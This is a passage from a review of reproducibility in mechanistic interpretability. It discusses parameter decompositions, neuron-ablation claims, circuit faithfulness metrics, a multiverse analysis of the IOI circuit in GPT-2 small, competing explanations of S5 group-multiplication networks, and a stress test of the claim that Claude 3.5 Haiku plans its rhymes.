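| VPD, whole parts before training | 0.01 |
| VPD, parts grouped into components | 0.32 |
| Transcoders trained on the model's final output | 0.44 |
| Transcoders trained on each layer's output | 0.81 |

The figure for whole parts exaggerates the disagreement between runs. The similarity of two rank-one matrices is the product of the similarities of their reading and writing vectors, so a pair that barely meets a 0.7 threshold on both vectors scores only 0.49. Still, the average writing vector has no close counterpart in a second run. Grouping the parts raised the average only from 0.28 to 0.32. If rotation within larger components were the main cause of the disagreement, grouping might have raised it more, although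 the groups may also differ between runs.

Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much these figures matter. They suspect that many equally good solutions exist, because a network is easier to train when good solutions are plentiful. Many different decompositions may describe the computation correctly. They still consider consistency desirable but care more about whether the parts reflect what the network does.

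This view conflicts with that of Song and colleagues, and the transcoder results illustrate the disagreement. Transcoders trained on each layer's output were the most consistent, probably because having to reproduce a layer's full output constrains them more than having to reproduce only what affects the prediction. But VPD reproduced the network's output better for a given number of active parts, so choosing a method by consistency alone would have favoured the less accurate description.

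The paper also claims that VPD avoids feature splitting. When the team made the transcoder dictionary eight times larger, 57% of the features in the small version had more than one match in the large one. The figure for VPD was 2.7% with the same increase. However, a match required a similarity above 0.5 between writing vectors, and the average best match between VPD runs of equal size was only 0.48. Many VPD parts may therefore have had no match, so the low figure is weak evidence that the parts stay the same when the decomposition grows.

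### Decomposing only the prompts of interest

In the workshop paper *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) look only for the parts of a network that process chosen inputs. One large remainder in each weight matrix holds everything else. During training, the network must still work on the chosen inputs when the remainder is ablated, while on ordinary text the remainder stays fully active. Ordinary text is included because a few prompts cover only a small range of activations and would leave the parts arbitrary outside that range.

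They applied this to the same four-layer model, using two lines of Python, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which the model completes with "np" and "pd". The resulting parts are in effect a circuit for those prompts, so the experiment is close to a direct test of whether better units make circuits reproducible. Decompositions from two seeds agreed strongly, especially in their reading vectors, but the writing vectors in the query and key matrices matched less well. Vigouroux and Sharkey attribute this to drift, since the features that match a query to a key can rotate in both without affecting the attention pattern. This is another case of local ambiguity.

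The second check used nested targets, comparing a joint decomposition for two prompts with a separate decomposition for each. The parts in the joint decomposition should be the union of the parts in the single-prompt decompositions. Of the 77 joint parts, 69 had a strong match in at least one single-prompt decomposition. Eighteen matched only the numpy decomposition, 19 only the pandas decomposition, and 32 both.

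These results are encouraging, but they come from two seeds and two very similar prompts. The parts found also depend on which prompts are targeted. The same two prompts activate 1,708 parts in the full decomposition of this model, about 22 times as many as the targeted decomposition found. Vigouroux and Sharkey explain that parts always active together on the target prompts can merge into one. An analyst who added a third prompt might therefore find different parts, even with the same method and network.

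Smaller parts also do not solve the problem of heads A and B. Vigouroux and Sharkey built a toy model with two attention layers, each able to copy a number on its own. The decomposition left out many of the redundant parts, because one of the duplicates was enough to reproduce the output. They also found preliminary signs of missing duplicates when they decomposed the language model's processing of CSS, the code that sets the appearance of web pages. The numpy and pandas decomposition of a larger, 12-layer model seemed complete.

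Exchanging the writing vectors of two pairs of parts in that 12-layer model made it complete "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np". Most other predictions hardly changed. The edit shows that these parts give precise control over the behaviour, but a different set of parts might have done so too.

### Neurons as ready-made units

Neurons avoid the problem of seeds because they are already part of the network. An MLP block applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so rotating the neurons would normally change what the network computes. Two analysts will therefore always have the same list of neurons, although they may disagree about which ones matter.

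In the 2026 essay "Neural networks are already clean", Goodfire argued that many individual MLP neurons are already interpretable. One example is a riddle about the villain of *The Lion King*, which the language model Qwen3-32B answers correctly with "Scar". When the team removed 18 neurons associated with the film, the answer became "Simba", and the probability of "Scar" fell to 0.24. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left it at 0.91.

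Yavuz (2026), in the preprint *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, accepts this as a genuine causal experiment but notes that the team did not explain in its write-up how it chose the size of the group or whether fewer neurons would have been enough. He adds that a different group might have had the same effect. Yavuz could not run a 32-billion-parameter model, so he studied the same kind of effect in four models with 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters. He used groups of 12 neurons, which were small enough for him to test all 4,096 subsets of each.

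His first study shows how a group of neurons can look more specific than it is. In Qwen3-0.6B, setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct capital city by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' values with those from other capital questions had almost no effect. Their activity was nearly the same for every question, so the experiment provides no evidence that they carry information about a particular city.

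The second study used questions with two steps, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The model has to identify Simba before it can name Scar. Yavuz selected 12 neurons for each question and set them to the values they had when the model answered only the first step. In Qwen3-1.7B, this made the intermediate answer more likely than the correct one on 10 of 11 questions. The same happened on 10 of 11 and 8 of 10 questions in the other two models, but never with random neurons.

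The full group was rarely necessary. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that changed the answer had four neurons in one model, seven in another and eight in the third. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group worked, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer. These counts are based on which answer the model gave a higher probability, and Yavuz did not check the separate subsets by having the model generate its answers.

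The separate subsets need not be separate mechanisms. Suppose each of 12 neurons reduces the lead of the correct answer by 0.5. If the lead is 2, any five neurons will reverse it, so two subsets can each reverse it without sharing a neuron, and there are many such pairs. If the lead is 3.5, reversing it takes eight neurons, and any two groups of eight must share at least four. In both cases the network has one mechanism with 12 small contributors, and only the analyst's threshold has changed.

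Yavuz's data largely fit this explanation. Adding up the neurons' individual effects predicted the effects of subsets fairly well. Separate subsets existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the lead was below 4, but in only 4 of the 13 where it was larger. He chose the cut-off after seeing some of the results and calls the finding exploratory.

The study also has limits that could bias its results in either direction. It tested up to 11 questions per model, changed neurons only at the last token, and considered only subsets of the 12 neurons already selected. Copying values from an unrelated question also weakened the correct answer considerably, so part of the effect came from general disruption. Yavuz does not claim to refute the Goodfire result.

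He recommends that such demonstrations report the initial lead, the sizes of the subsets that suffice, and a control using values from other inputs. A second analyst would also find a list of neurons with their individual effects easier to compare than a minimal group, because two analysts could agree closely on those effects and still publish groups with no neurons in common.

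## How far the answer moves when a second analyst makes other reasonable choices

Two analysts with the same list of edges can still disagree about a circuit, because its faithfulness score depends on how they test it. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) showed this for several published circuits in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. Mahale later asked how often the conclusion changes when the second analyst also repeats the search with other settings.

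### One circuit, many scores

An ablation test involves at least six choices. The analyst decides how finely to divide the network, whether to ablate whole components, single edges or complete paths, what value to substitute, and at which token positions. The other two choices are whether to remove information from a clean run or restore it in a corrupted one, and whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier papers and found that no two made the same six choices.

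Miller's team then retested the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues had scored it at 87% by replacing whole heads with their average activation, except at the token positions where they claimed a head mattered. The table shows the results when Miller's team changed one part of this test.

| Change to the original test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of whole heads | Much higher |
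| Substitute values from a corrupted prompt instead of averages | Lower, but reliably so only for whole heads |
| Stop distinguishing between token positions | Lower |
| Compute the averages from more prompts | Higher |
| Use only prompts whose answer is the second name | Higher than when it is the first |
| Calculate a percentage for each prompt, then average | Much higher |

Depending on the combination, scores ranged from below 0%, where the circuit preferred the wrong name, to above 100%, where it preferred the right name more strongly than the full network did. The edge-level test at specific token positions, which is closest to what Wang's team had claimed about the circuit, gave a median score well over 100%. Miller and colleagues argue that such scores would have made Wang's team much less confident and might have led them to include different edges.

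The last change in the table is only in whether the analyst averages across prompts before or after dividing the circuit's logit difference by the full network's. Suppose the network has a logit difference of 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, while the circuit has 3 and 1. The averages are 2.25 and 2, so the circuit recovers 89% of the network's logit difference. If the analyst divides first, the circuit recovers 75% on one prompt and 200% on the other, for an average of 137.5%. In the real data, a few prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent. Even the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, so a circuit that matched the network on average could be far off on a single prompt.

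Two other published circuits were just as sensitive to the ablation method. One completes the documentation of a Python function in a small model with four attention layers. Its discoverers tested it by replacing the outputs of whole attention heads with values from another prompt. When Miller's team ablated edges instead, the circuit performed much better with average values than with values from another prompt.

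The other circuit recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. With average values, even a completely ablated network guesses correctly about a third of the time. With values from a corrupted prompt, both the ablated network and the circuit scored 0%, because the corrupted prompt always named an athlete from a different sport, which pushed the answer towards that sport. The original researchers wanted to locate where the model recalls the fact and had not claimed to find the whole circuit, so this result doesn't refute their work.

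### When the test changes the question

Miller's team also studied Tracr models, tiny transformers compiled from a program rather than trained. Since the program is known, the correct circuit should be too. Chen and colleagues cite Tracr as an example of benchmarks that assume a single correct mechanism.

One Tracr model reads a string of letters and outputs, at each position, the share of letters so far that are "x". An edge from its input to an attention head carries only the positions of the letters. Replacing the activation on this edge with its value from another string changes nothing, because the positions are the same in every string. Setting the activation to zero removes the positions and breaks the computation. An analyst who uses zero ablation will therefore include the edge in the circuit, while one who uses resampling will leave it out.

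Earlier researchers tested three discovery methods that rely on resampling, using the zero-ablation circuit as the correct answer, and all three appeared to make mistakes. When Miller's team used the resampling circuit as the reference and had all three methods score edges, each recovered it perfectly.

Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts does not define a best circuit until the analyst also chooses the ablation and the metric. For IOI, setting activations to zero removes the information that a name should come next, so the circuit has to include the components that supply it. Replacing activations with their averages over similar prompts preserves this information, so the circuit only has to determine which name comes next. Two analysts who make different choices here are studying different tasks, and both can be right. This does not justify disagreements that come from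 choices that leave the task unchanged, such as how many prompts to average over.

### Running every combination of choices

Miller's team mostly kept the circuit fixed and varied the test. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, a single-author preprint from August 2026, Mahale also varied the search for the circuit. He used multiverse analysis, a method from psychology in which researchers run every defensible combination of analytic choices and report how much the results vary. He studied only one task, IOI, in one model, GPT-2 small.

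He varied seven choices:

- the discovery objective, which determines how the method scores edges;
- the type of ablation;
- the way of corrupting prompts;
- the metric for evaluating the circuit;
- the threshold on that metric;
- the variant of the prompts;
- the random seed.

Every setting came from a published implementation, and Mahale posted his analysis plan publicly before starting the main run. Together the choices gave 15,840 specifications, of which 7,561 produced a circuit that his code could turn into a statement about which layers dominate and how large the circuit is. He discarded the other 8,279 under rules he had set in advance.

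Mahale summarises the disagreement in two numbers. The flip rate is the share of all pairs of specifications that lead to different statements. The modal share is the share of specifications that lead to the most common statement. If $n_c$ of $N$ specifications lead to statement $c$, then

$$F = 1-\sum_c \frac{n_c(n_c-1)}{N(N-1)}, \qquad \pi^* = \max_c \frac{n_c}{N}.$$

A statement passes at tolerance $\alpha$ if $\pi^* \geq 1-\alpha$.

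Suppose 100 specifications produce three different statements, with counts of 85, 10 and 5. Of the 4,950 pairs of specifications, 85 × 10 + 85 × 5 + 10 × 5 = 1,325 disagree, so the flip rate is 0.27. The modal share is 0.85, which passes at $\alpha=0.2$ but not at $\alpha=0.1$.

The pass rule is more lenient than it may seem. If the modal share is exactly 0.8, the statement passes at $\alpha=0.2$, but two analysts who each choose a specification at random will reach different statements about a third of the time.

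### How often the statement changed

The flip rate for IOI was 73.2% (95% confidence interval 72.5% to 73.8%). The modal share was 41.1%, so the most common statement would pass only at a tolerance of about 0.59 or more. The median overlap between two circuits was 4%.

Mahale then calculated the flip rate among specifications that share one setting.

| Choice that both analysts share | Flip rate |
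|---|---|
| None | 73.2% |
| Evaluation metric | 59.4% |
| Ablation | 70.1% |
| Discovery objective | 70.2% |
| Threshold | 70.7% |
| Prompt corruption | 70.9% |
| Prompt variant | 72.3% |
| Random seed | 73.1% |

Agreeing on the metric helps most, but most pairs still disagree. Agreeing on the seed makes almost no difference. The seed could still matter on its own, because fixing it cannot restore agreement when the other six choices already lead to different statements. Measuring its effect would require changing the seed while keeping the other six choices fixed.

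Measuring edge overlap can mislead someone writing a standard. The choice of metric accounts for only 0.7% of the variation in which edges the circuits contain, but it affects the statements more than any other choice does. Mahale points out that a standards body that looked only at the edges would standardise the ablation and solve very little of the problem.

### Much of the disagreement is about size

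The circuits ranged from ten edges to 10,000, which is almost a third of the network. About a third of the circuits had ten edges, and over a quarter had 10,000. Analysts whose circuits differ this much in size will naturally make different statements if those statements mention size. Mahale therefore removed size from the statement, leaving only the dominant group of layers, and compared circuits with the same number of edges. The flip rate fell to 27.1%, still above the threshold in his plan.

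That figure probably understates the disagreement among circuits that an analyst would want to publish. All 2,692 circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 edges led to the same statement, presumably because they involve nearly every component. They count as perfect agreement, but almost any circuit of that size would have led to it. Mahale also gives flip rates for each size, using a slightly more detailed statement. Their average, weighted by the number of pairs, is 27.5%, or about 45% without the two largest sizes.

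Circuit size also affects the median overlap of 4%. If one circuit has at least 25 times as many edges as another, their overlap cannot exceed 4%, even if the larger contains the smaller. This applies to about 47% of all pairs in the study. The mix of sizes therefore almost guarantees a low median, so the median provides little evidence that analysts with circuits of similar size would choose different edges.

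### Comparison with random circuits

A null baseline should show how much of the agreement would arise by chance. For each circuit in the study, Mahale built one of the same size from random edges, and repeated the whole process 1,000 times. The random circuits had a flip rate of 67.7%, so they appeared more consistent than the discovered ones.

He attributes this result to the large random circuits. A random circuit with 1,000 edges or more touches all 156 components, so it can lead to only one statement. When he compared circuits of equal size, the order reversed, and random circuits had a higher flip rate (42.3%) than discovered ones (27.5%).

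The averages combine opposite results for small and medium-sized circuits. At every size up to 200 edges, discovered circuits were more consistent than random ones, with flip rates of 34% to 58% compared with 64% to 73%. From 500 to 2,000 edges, they were less consistent, with flip rates of 43% to 57% compared with at most 14% for random circuits. Random circuits are consistent at these sizes only because they contain no information about the task. Their edges spread evenly across the network, so statements about them barely change once there are enough edges. Discovered circuits can concentrate in particular layers, and those layers can differ between specifications.

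### The discarded specifications

Just over half of the specifications produced no statement and were discarded, with more lost under some metrics than others. This could have changed the result in either direction. Suppose two metrics have 100 specifications each, and each metric always leads to its own statement, so the modal share is 50%. If 80 specifications under the second metric are discarded, the counts become 100 and 20, the modal share rises to 83%, and the first metric's statement passes at $\alpha=0.2$ although the metrics disagree as much as before.

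In Mahale's study, even if all 8,279 discarded specifications had led to the most common statement at that tolerance, its share would have been only 72%. The statement would still have failed at $\alpha=0.2$, though it would have passed at 0.3. The exact flip rate is less certain because it gives more weight to metrics under which more specifications survived.

Mahale also argues that his flip rate is a lower bound for the field because the software he used does not include every defensible setting. This does not follow, because adding specifications can introduce new disagreement but can also lower the flip rate if the new results support the most common statement.

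It is also unclear which settings belong in the grid, because a multiverse analysis assumes that they all answer the same question. The Tracr example suggests that different ablations can define different tasks, and some metrics check whether a circuit works alone while others check whether the network fails without it. An analyst could defend two such choices without expecting them to give the same circuit. The disagreement is still just as serious for someone who reads only the final statement, unless that statement explains which question the analyst asked.

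### The choice of statement

The flip rate also depends on the rules for describing a circuit in words. If the rules produced only the statement "attention heads contribute to this behaviour", nearly every specification would lead to it, and it would pass at any tolerance. If the rules listed every edge, almost every pair of specifications would disagree. Mahale chose the rules before seeing the results, so he could not adjust them to get a particular flip rate, but other sensible rules could have given a different rate.

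Some flips may occur only because a circuit lies on the border between two categories. In those cases, the share of edges in each group of layers would change only slightly. But two circuits could both be labeled "late layers" even though one copies the right name and the other suppresses the wrong one, and neither flip rate nor modal share would reflect that difference.

*Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) uses a synthetic task involving Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. It found that overlap between circuits was unstable and depended on which subgraph the analyst reported. The paper recommends that every claim specify the subgraph, the pruning threshold and the level at which the analyst compares circuits.

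### What a kappa of 0.015 means

Different statements could still describe one mechanism. To test this, Mahale recorded whether each circuit gave the right name on each prompt. On average, two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60.3% of prompts. He corrected this figure for chance with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected from two unrelated circuits with the same accuracies. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. The result was 0.015, which implies an expected agreement of about 59.7%. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable, and offers this as his answer to Bayat Makou and colleagues.

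Near-chance accuracy is a simpler explanation for the low kappa of the smallest circuits. The prompts contain two candidate names, so guessing is right half the time, and accuracy in the study was as low as 51% at small sizes. Two circuits with chance accuracy will have a kappa near zero whatever edges they contain. They may be incomplete pieces of the same mechanism or have nothing to do with the task.

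Very small circuits may fail because of how the method selects their edges. Bayat Makou and colleagues warn that methods such as EAP-IG rank edges one by one, so the top-ranked edges may not form a connected route through the network. In their copying task, EAP-IG circuits needed 1.5 to 5 times as many edges as ACDC circuits to reach half of the full network's accuracy. In the four larger models, they needed 14% to 27% of all edges. By comparison, a third of Mahale's circuits had ten of 32,491 edges, or about 0.03%.

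Guessing cannot explain the whole result, because kappa stayed between 0.016 and 0.047 at every size while accuracy rose to 95%. At 95% accuracy, kappa depends on a few errors. Suppose two circuits each fail on five of 100 prompts. If they share one failure, they agree on 92 prompts, compared with 90.5 expected by chance, and kappa is 0.16. If they share none, kappa is slightly below zero. The failures of Mahale's accurate circuits were therefore mostly unrelated.

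Unrelated failures are weak evidence that two circuits use different mechanisms. During the test, every ablated edge carries an activation from another prompt or an average, which can cause errors that have little to do with the circuit. Miller's team found that a single circuit can score very differently under different ablations, so kappa might be well below 1 even for a circuit compared with itself under two ablations. In Bayat Makou's study, kappa was also near zero for circuits from the same frequency band, yet those circuits were accurate and worked on each other's prompts.

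Mahale had also predicted that statements would vary more than the circuits' behaviour. Overall they did, with different statements in 73.2% of pairs and disagreement between circuits on 39.7% of prompts. When he compared circuits of equal size, the gap reached the ten percentage points he required at only four of ten sizes, and at five sizes the circuits' behaviour varied more than the statements. The overall gap therefore came mainly from the mix of sizes, and Mahale warns that reporting it alone would be misleading.

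### An experiment that could decide

The two studies do not directly contradict each other. Bayat Makou and colleagues changed the prompts but kept one discovery method and one threshold per model, whereas Mahale changed almost everything. Circuits could be interchangeable within one specification and still differ between specifications.

Two more checks by Bayat Makou's team come closer to Mahale's question. In the first, they moved the ACDC threshold one step up or down, which changed the 1.4B model's circuit from 2,097 edges to 1,197 or 3,770. The circuit's accuracy on other word frequencies, relative to its accuracy on its own condition, changed by at most 5.5 percentage points in any model. Large differences in size can therefore matter little for transfer, at least among circuits that already work. This is reassuring because choosing the threshold took some judgement. A program narrowed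 the candidates by size and accuracy, and a person then picked one for each model.

The second check was less favourable. ACDC and EAP-IG circuits of equal size overlapped by 0.28 to 0.60, and the EAP-IG circuits performed far worse than the ACDC circuits when each was run on its own.

A decisive experiment would use only those of Mahale's circuits that perform the task well alone, for example with at least 90% accuracy at edge level. It would compare circuits of similar size on the same new prompts and under the same ablation. The comparison would use the logit difference on each prompt rather than the number of right answers, because the logit difference also shows how strongly a circuit's output favors one name. As a baseline, the analyst would run each circuit twice with different corrupted prompts and measure how closely the two runs agree.

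If two circuits agreed with each other about as well as each agreed with itself, their different edges would probably be harmless. If they agreed much less, they would differ in behaviour despite their similar accuracy. To find out whether the network has separate routes, the analyst could then remove the edges that only one circuit uses and check whether the other still works. If very few circuits passed the initial accuracy requirement, much of the 73.2% flip rate would come from circuits that never explained the behaviour. Mahale could check this last possibility without another search, because he has stored the verdicts for each prompt.

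### The planned replication on a second model

Mahale has published a plan to repeat the study on Pythia-160M, including criteria for a successful replication. The plan uses a grid of 924 cells and three seeds, compared with 1,320 cells and five seeds in the original. He had not run any of it when the preprint appeared in August 2026, but he promised to add the results to a later version, whatever they were. He has also designed a test on a second task but has not run it.

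Pythia-160M is a useful choice because the benefit of sharing a prompt variant, which was only 0.8 points in GPT-2 small, could be different there. Franco and colleagues found that IOI circuits vary systematically between prompt templates, and that the main source of this variation depends on the model. Until the Pythia-160M results are available, the flip rate of 73.2% describes one network on one task.

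## What happened when outsiders tried to reproduce published findings

In most of the studies described so far, a team varied its own method. Occasionally, outsiders have tried to find another team's published mechanism again. They have trained new copies of small networks that multiply permutations, tested whether other language models plan their rhymes as Claude 3.5 Haiku was claimed to, and tested the IOI circuit in the original GPT-2 small.

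### Two explanations of how a network multiplies permutations

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained small networks to output the product of two elements of a group, which is a set of operations that one can combine and undo. One such group, $S_5$, consists of the 120 permutations, or rearrangements, of five objects. The product of two permutations is the result of doing one after the other. $S_5$ gives only 14,400 possible inputs, one for each ordered pair of permutations, so researchers can check all of them.

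The network has one hidden layer. Each neuron adds a number that depends on the first input, $x$, to a number that depends on the second, $y$, and replaces a negative total with zero (an operation called ReLU). The score for each candidate answer $z$ is

$$f(z\mid x,y)=c(z)+\sum_i u_i(z)\,\mathrm{ReLU}[\,l_i(x)+r_i(y)\,].$$

The dispute is about what the numbers $l_i$, $r_i$ and $u_i$ encode.

Chughtai and colleagues answered with representation theory. A representation $\rho$ assigns a matrix to every group element, so that multiplying two of the matrices gives the matrix of the product. They proposed that the network works in three steps:

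1. It looks up the matrices $\rho(x)$ and $\rho(y)$.
2. Its neurons multiply them, which gives $\rho(xy)$.
3. For each candidate $z$, it computes the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of $\rho(xy)\rho(z^{-1})$. The trace is largest for the identity matrix, which results when $z=xy$.

They had good evidence for this algorithm. In their main $S_5$ network, the patterns that it predicts for just two representations explained 84.8% of the variation in the logits. Of the 128 neurons, 126 fell into two groups that matched these representations, and the other two were never active. Removing the $\rho(xy)$ component of the larger representation raised the loss from almost zero to 7.55, which is worse than random guessing. Removing the parts that the algorithm treats as noise did no harm.

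Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) recreated the setup in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and reached a different conclusion. They trained 128 networks on $S_5$ and 100 on the permutations of six objects. In their account, the neurons sort permutations into cosets, which are sets of permutations that agree in some respect, such as which object they move to the first position.

To see how one of their example neurons works, suppose $y$ acts first and moves the person in seat 5 to seat $k$, and $x$ then moves the person in seat $j$ to seat 1. The neuron assigns $x$ the value 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 as $j$ goes from 1 to 5, and assigns $y$ the same values with the opposite sign as $k$ goes from 1 to 5. The total is $2(k-j)$, which is zero exactly when $j=k$, and therefore exactly when the product moves the person in seat 5 to seat 1.

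ReLU also turns negative totals into zero, so the network needs a second neuron with reversed signs for the cases where $k$ is smaller than $j$. If either neuron is active, the product can't move the person in seat 5 to seat 1. There are 25 combinations of starting seat and destination, and ruling out the wrong ones leaves a single permutation.

This account also had good evidence. More than 99% of neurons varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than overall, and most hardly varied within them at all. Removing the remaining neurons left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 $S_5$ networks.

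Stander and colleagues also reproduced part of the earlier evidence. Their networks concentrated on particular representations, and the logits followed the predicted patterns. But the researchers found no evidence that the weights stored the matrices or that the neurons multiplied them, except in a one-dimensional representation that only records whether a permutation is odd or even.

### How a third team reconciled them

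Both explanations looked right because coset neurons resemble representation neurons. Any function that is constant on cosets consists of entries from a limited set of representations. Ablating those representations therefore damages the network whichever explanation is correct.

Still, the matrix multiplication explanation didn't account for why neurons take only a handful of values. Functions that are constant on cosets generally mix several representations, so the coset explanation didn't account for why each neuron uses only one.

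Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that accounts for both observations. In the main representation of $S_5$, every permutation corresponds to a 4×4 matrix that shuffles five evenly spaced vectors among themselves. Each neuron uses two of these vectors, $b$ and $b'$, and a direction $a$ that all the neurons for that representation share. Up to scaling, its weights are

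$$l(x)=b^\top\rho(x)\,a,\qquad r(y)=-a^\top\rho(y)\,b',\qquad u(z)=-b^\top\rho(z)\,b'.$$

These weights are combinations of the matrix entries, as Chughtai's team had observed. They are also constant on cosets, because $b^\top\rho(x)$ can only be one of five vectors. The network has neurons for every pair $(b,b')$, and their contributions add up to

$$f(z\mid x,y)=-\sum_{b,b'} b^\top\rho(x^{-1}zy^{-1})\,b'\;\mathrm{ReLU}[\,a^\top(b-b')\,].$$

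When $z$ is the right answer, the matrix in the middle is the identity. The largest products, those of a vector with itself, are then multiplied by zero, so the sum subtracts none of them. For some representations, including the main one for $S_5$, Wu and colleagues prove that no other answer can score higher.

The new account also explains why networks in the 2023 results learned one four-dimensional representation much more often than another four-dimensional one. The smallest set of vectors that the matrices permute has five members for the common representation and ten for the rare one, so a complete circuit needs at least 25 neurons for the first and 100 for the second.

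### Testing the explanations

Stander's team had tested the coset account with interventions chosen to break the circuit in predictable ways. For example, replacing ReLU with the absolute value lets one neuron do what otherwise takes two, and this reduced the loss as expected.

Wu and colleagues repeated these interventions on networks trained to add numbers modulo 53, as on a clock with 53 hours. Because 53 is prime, this group has no subgroups that could form useful cosets. If the interventions were specific to cosets, they should have had different effects on these networks. The table shows average accuracy over 128 networks of each kind.

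| Intervention | $S_5$ (Stander and colleagues) | Addition modulo 53 (Wu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the two inputs' embeddings | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one embedding | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse both signs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with an average of +1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise with an average of −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

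Every intervention had an effect in the same direction in both kinds of network, and taking the absolute value reduced the loss in both. The original results were therefore consistent with the coset explanation but could not confirm it.

For a stricter test, Wu's team adapted a method from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), which converts an explanation into a guaranteed minimum accuracy. A program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly, and calculates the right answer's lead over every other answer in that network. It then calculates the most that the real network's departures from the ideal could reduce this lead. If the lead is 10 and the maximum reduction is 6, the real network must be right. If the maximum reduction is 12, the proof fails for that input, even if the network is right.

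A wrong explanation cannot produce a false guarantee, because the idealised network would then differ too much from the real one. The method is also faster than checking every input. Under the new account, the lead is the same for all 14,400 inputs, so the program only has to calculate it once.

Wu's team trained 100 new $S_5$ networks. For 45 of them, the program guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95%, in about a third of the time an exhaustive check takes. For roughly half, it guaranteed nothing. Many of these did not fit the explanation, either because their neurons did not share one direction $a$ or because some pairs of vectors were missing. The coset explanation gave a guarantee of 0% for every network. Wu and colleagues treat this as weak evidence against the coset explanation, since they may have made overly pessimistic assumptions when they turned it into a proof.

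The concentration on representations and the concentration on cosets both reproduced in all 100 networks. The proposed mechanisms did not reproduce, and the account that replaced them covers only about half of the networks.

The position paper *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) uses this dispute to argue for better auditing. It describes the two original accounts as partly correct but incomparable because the teams used different methods. That overstates the problem, since Wu's team did compare the accounts and proved that a neuron's input weights have both properties exactly when they have the form given above. The first two teams had mostly seen the same thing but drawn different conclusions about how the neurons work together.

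This supports the view that different explanations can describe the same mechanism. However, neither original explanation was complete enough to show that. The researchers also had advantages that nobody has with a language model, including a fully understood task and the ability to test every input.

### The claim that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes

A language model writes one token at a time. When it writes a rhyming poem, it could choose the rhyme at the end of the line, or choose it earlier and write towards it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) reported evidence of planning in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the model completed the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit".

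The team used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features, each of which can write to several later layers. The features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active on the newline token, before the model had written any of the second line. The team then suppressed these features and injected a feature for "green" from another poem, at one token position at a time. The final word changed only when they did this at the newline. In a separate test on 25 randomly chosen poems, injecting a planned-word feature made the line end with the injected word in 70% of cases.

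The paper reports that the team found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems, either because the transcoder missed them or because the model does not always plan. The paper does not give the steering strength, meaning how strongly the team suppressed and injected the features. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) states that nobody outside Anthropic has checked the result from start to finish, because the model and transcoder are proprietary.

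### A stress test on smaller models

Jacopin's single-author preprint, from September 2026, applies the same kind of intervention to open models. He separates the original result into three claims:

- Steering works at only one token position.
- That position is the newline before the line.
- Features for the planned word are active there before the model writes the line.

The first claim alone is not evidence of planning. Steering just before the rhyme could simply push the model towards a different next word.

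Jacopin calls his study a stress test because it differs from the original in several ways. His four models have 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, which he estimates makes them two to three orders of magnitude smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku, and their transcoders have far fewer features. The original team worked backwards from a completed line to the features that contributed to it. Jacopin lacked the tools for this, so he searched for features whose output pointed towards rhyming words. This kind of search tends to find features that make the model produce a word immediately, and could miss features that represent a plan. In his main tests, the prompt also ended just before the rhyme, so the model had nothing to plan.

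He ran seven test cases on five model-transcoder pairs, using two rhyme families for two of the pairs and one for each of the others. In each case, steering worked at only one position, which was the last token of the prompt in six cases and the token before it in the seventh. The newlines never affected the rhyme. In a larger set of 444 combinations of prompt and injected feature, 247 had a detectable effect, and it was always strongest at the last token.

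The single peak may show where steering has the most effect on the output rather than where the model determines the rhyme. Random features also had their strongest effect at the last token, although the effect was much weaker. An intervention there acts directly on the next word, whereas the effect of an earlier one has to pass through the rest of the text.

Steering also changed what the model wrote in only two of the seven cases, where the probability of the injected word reached 0.48 and 0.85. In another case the probability rose almost 34,000-fold but only to 0.009, so reporting the ratio alone would have made steering look far more successful than it was.

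Jacopin tested the third claim by examining every feature that was active at the newlines. Features pointing towards the coming rhyme were no more common there than in the middle of a line.

### Letting the model write the whole line

In a test closer to the original, Jacopin ended the prompt at a newline, steered the model there, and let it write the entire next line. He repeated this with four model-transcoder pairs and collected 8,640 lines.

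The intervention had a strong effect, but only on the next word. In one Gemma case, the injected word "around" became the first word of 703 of 720 lines, while no lines began with it without steering. A typical result was "Around the town, she went about," which starts with the injected word but still ends with the poem's own rhyme.

In that Gemma case, steering raised the number of lines ending in the injected word's rhyme group from 21 to 38 of 720, but the scoring rule also counted lines that merely repeated "around" at the end. When Jacopin excluded lines in which the injected word appeared before the end, the count was 20 without steering and 4 with it. He devised this correction after seeing the data, but even the original 38 of 720 is far below 70%.

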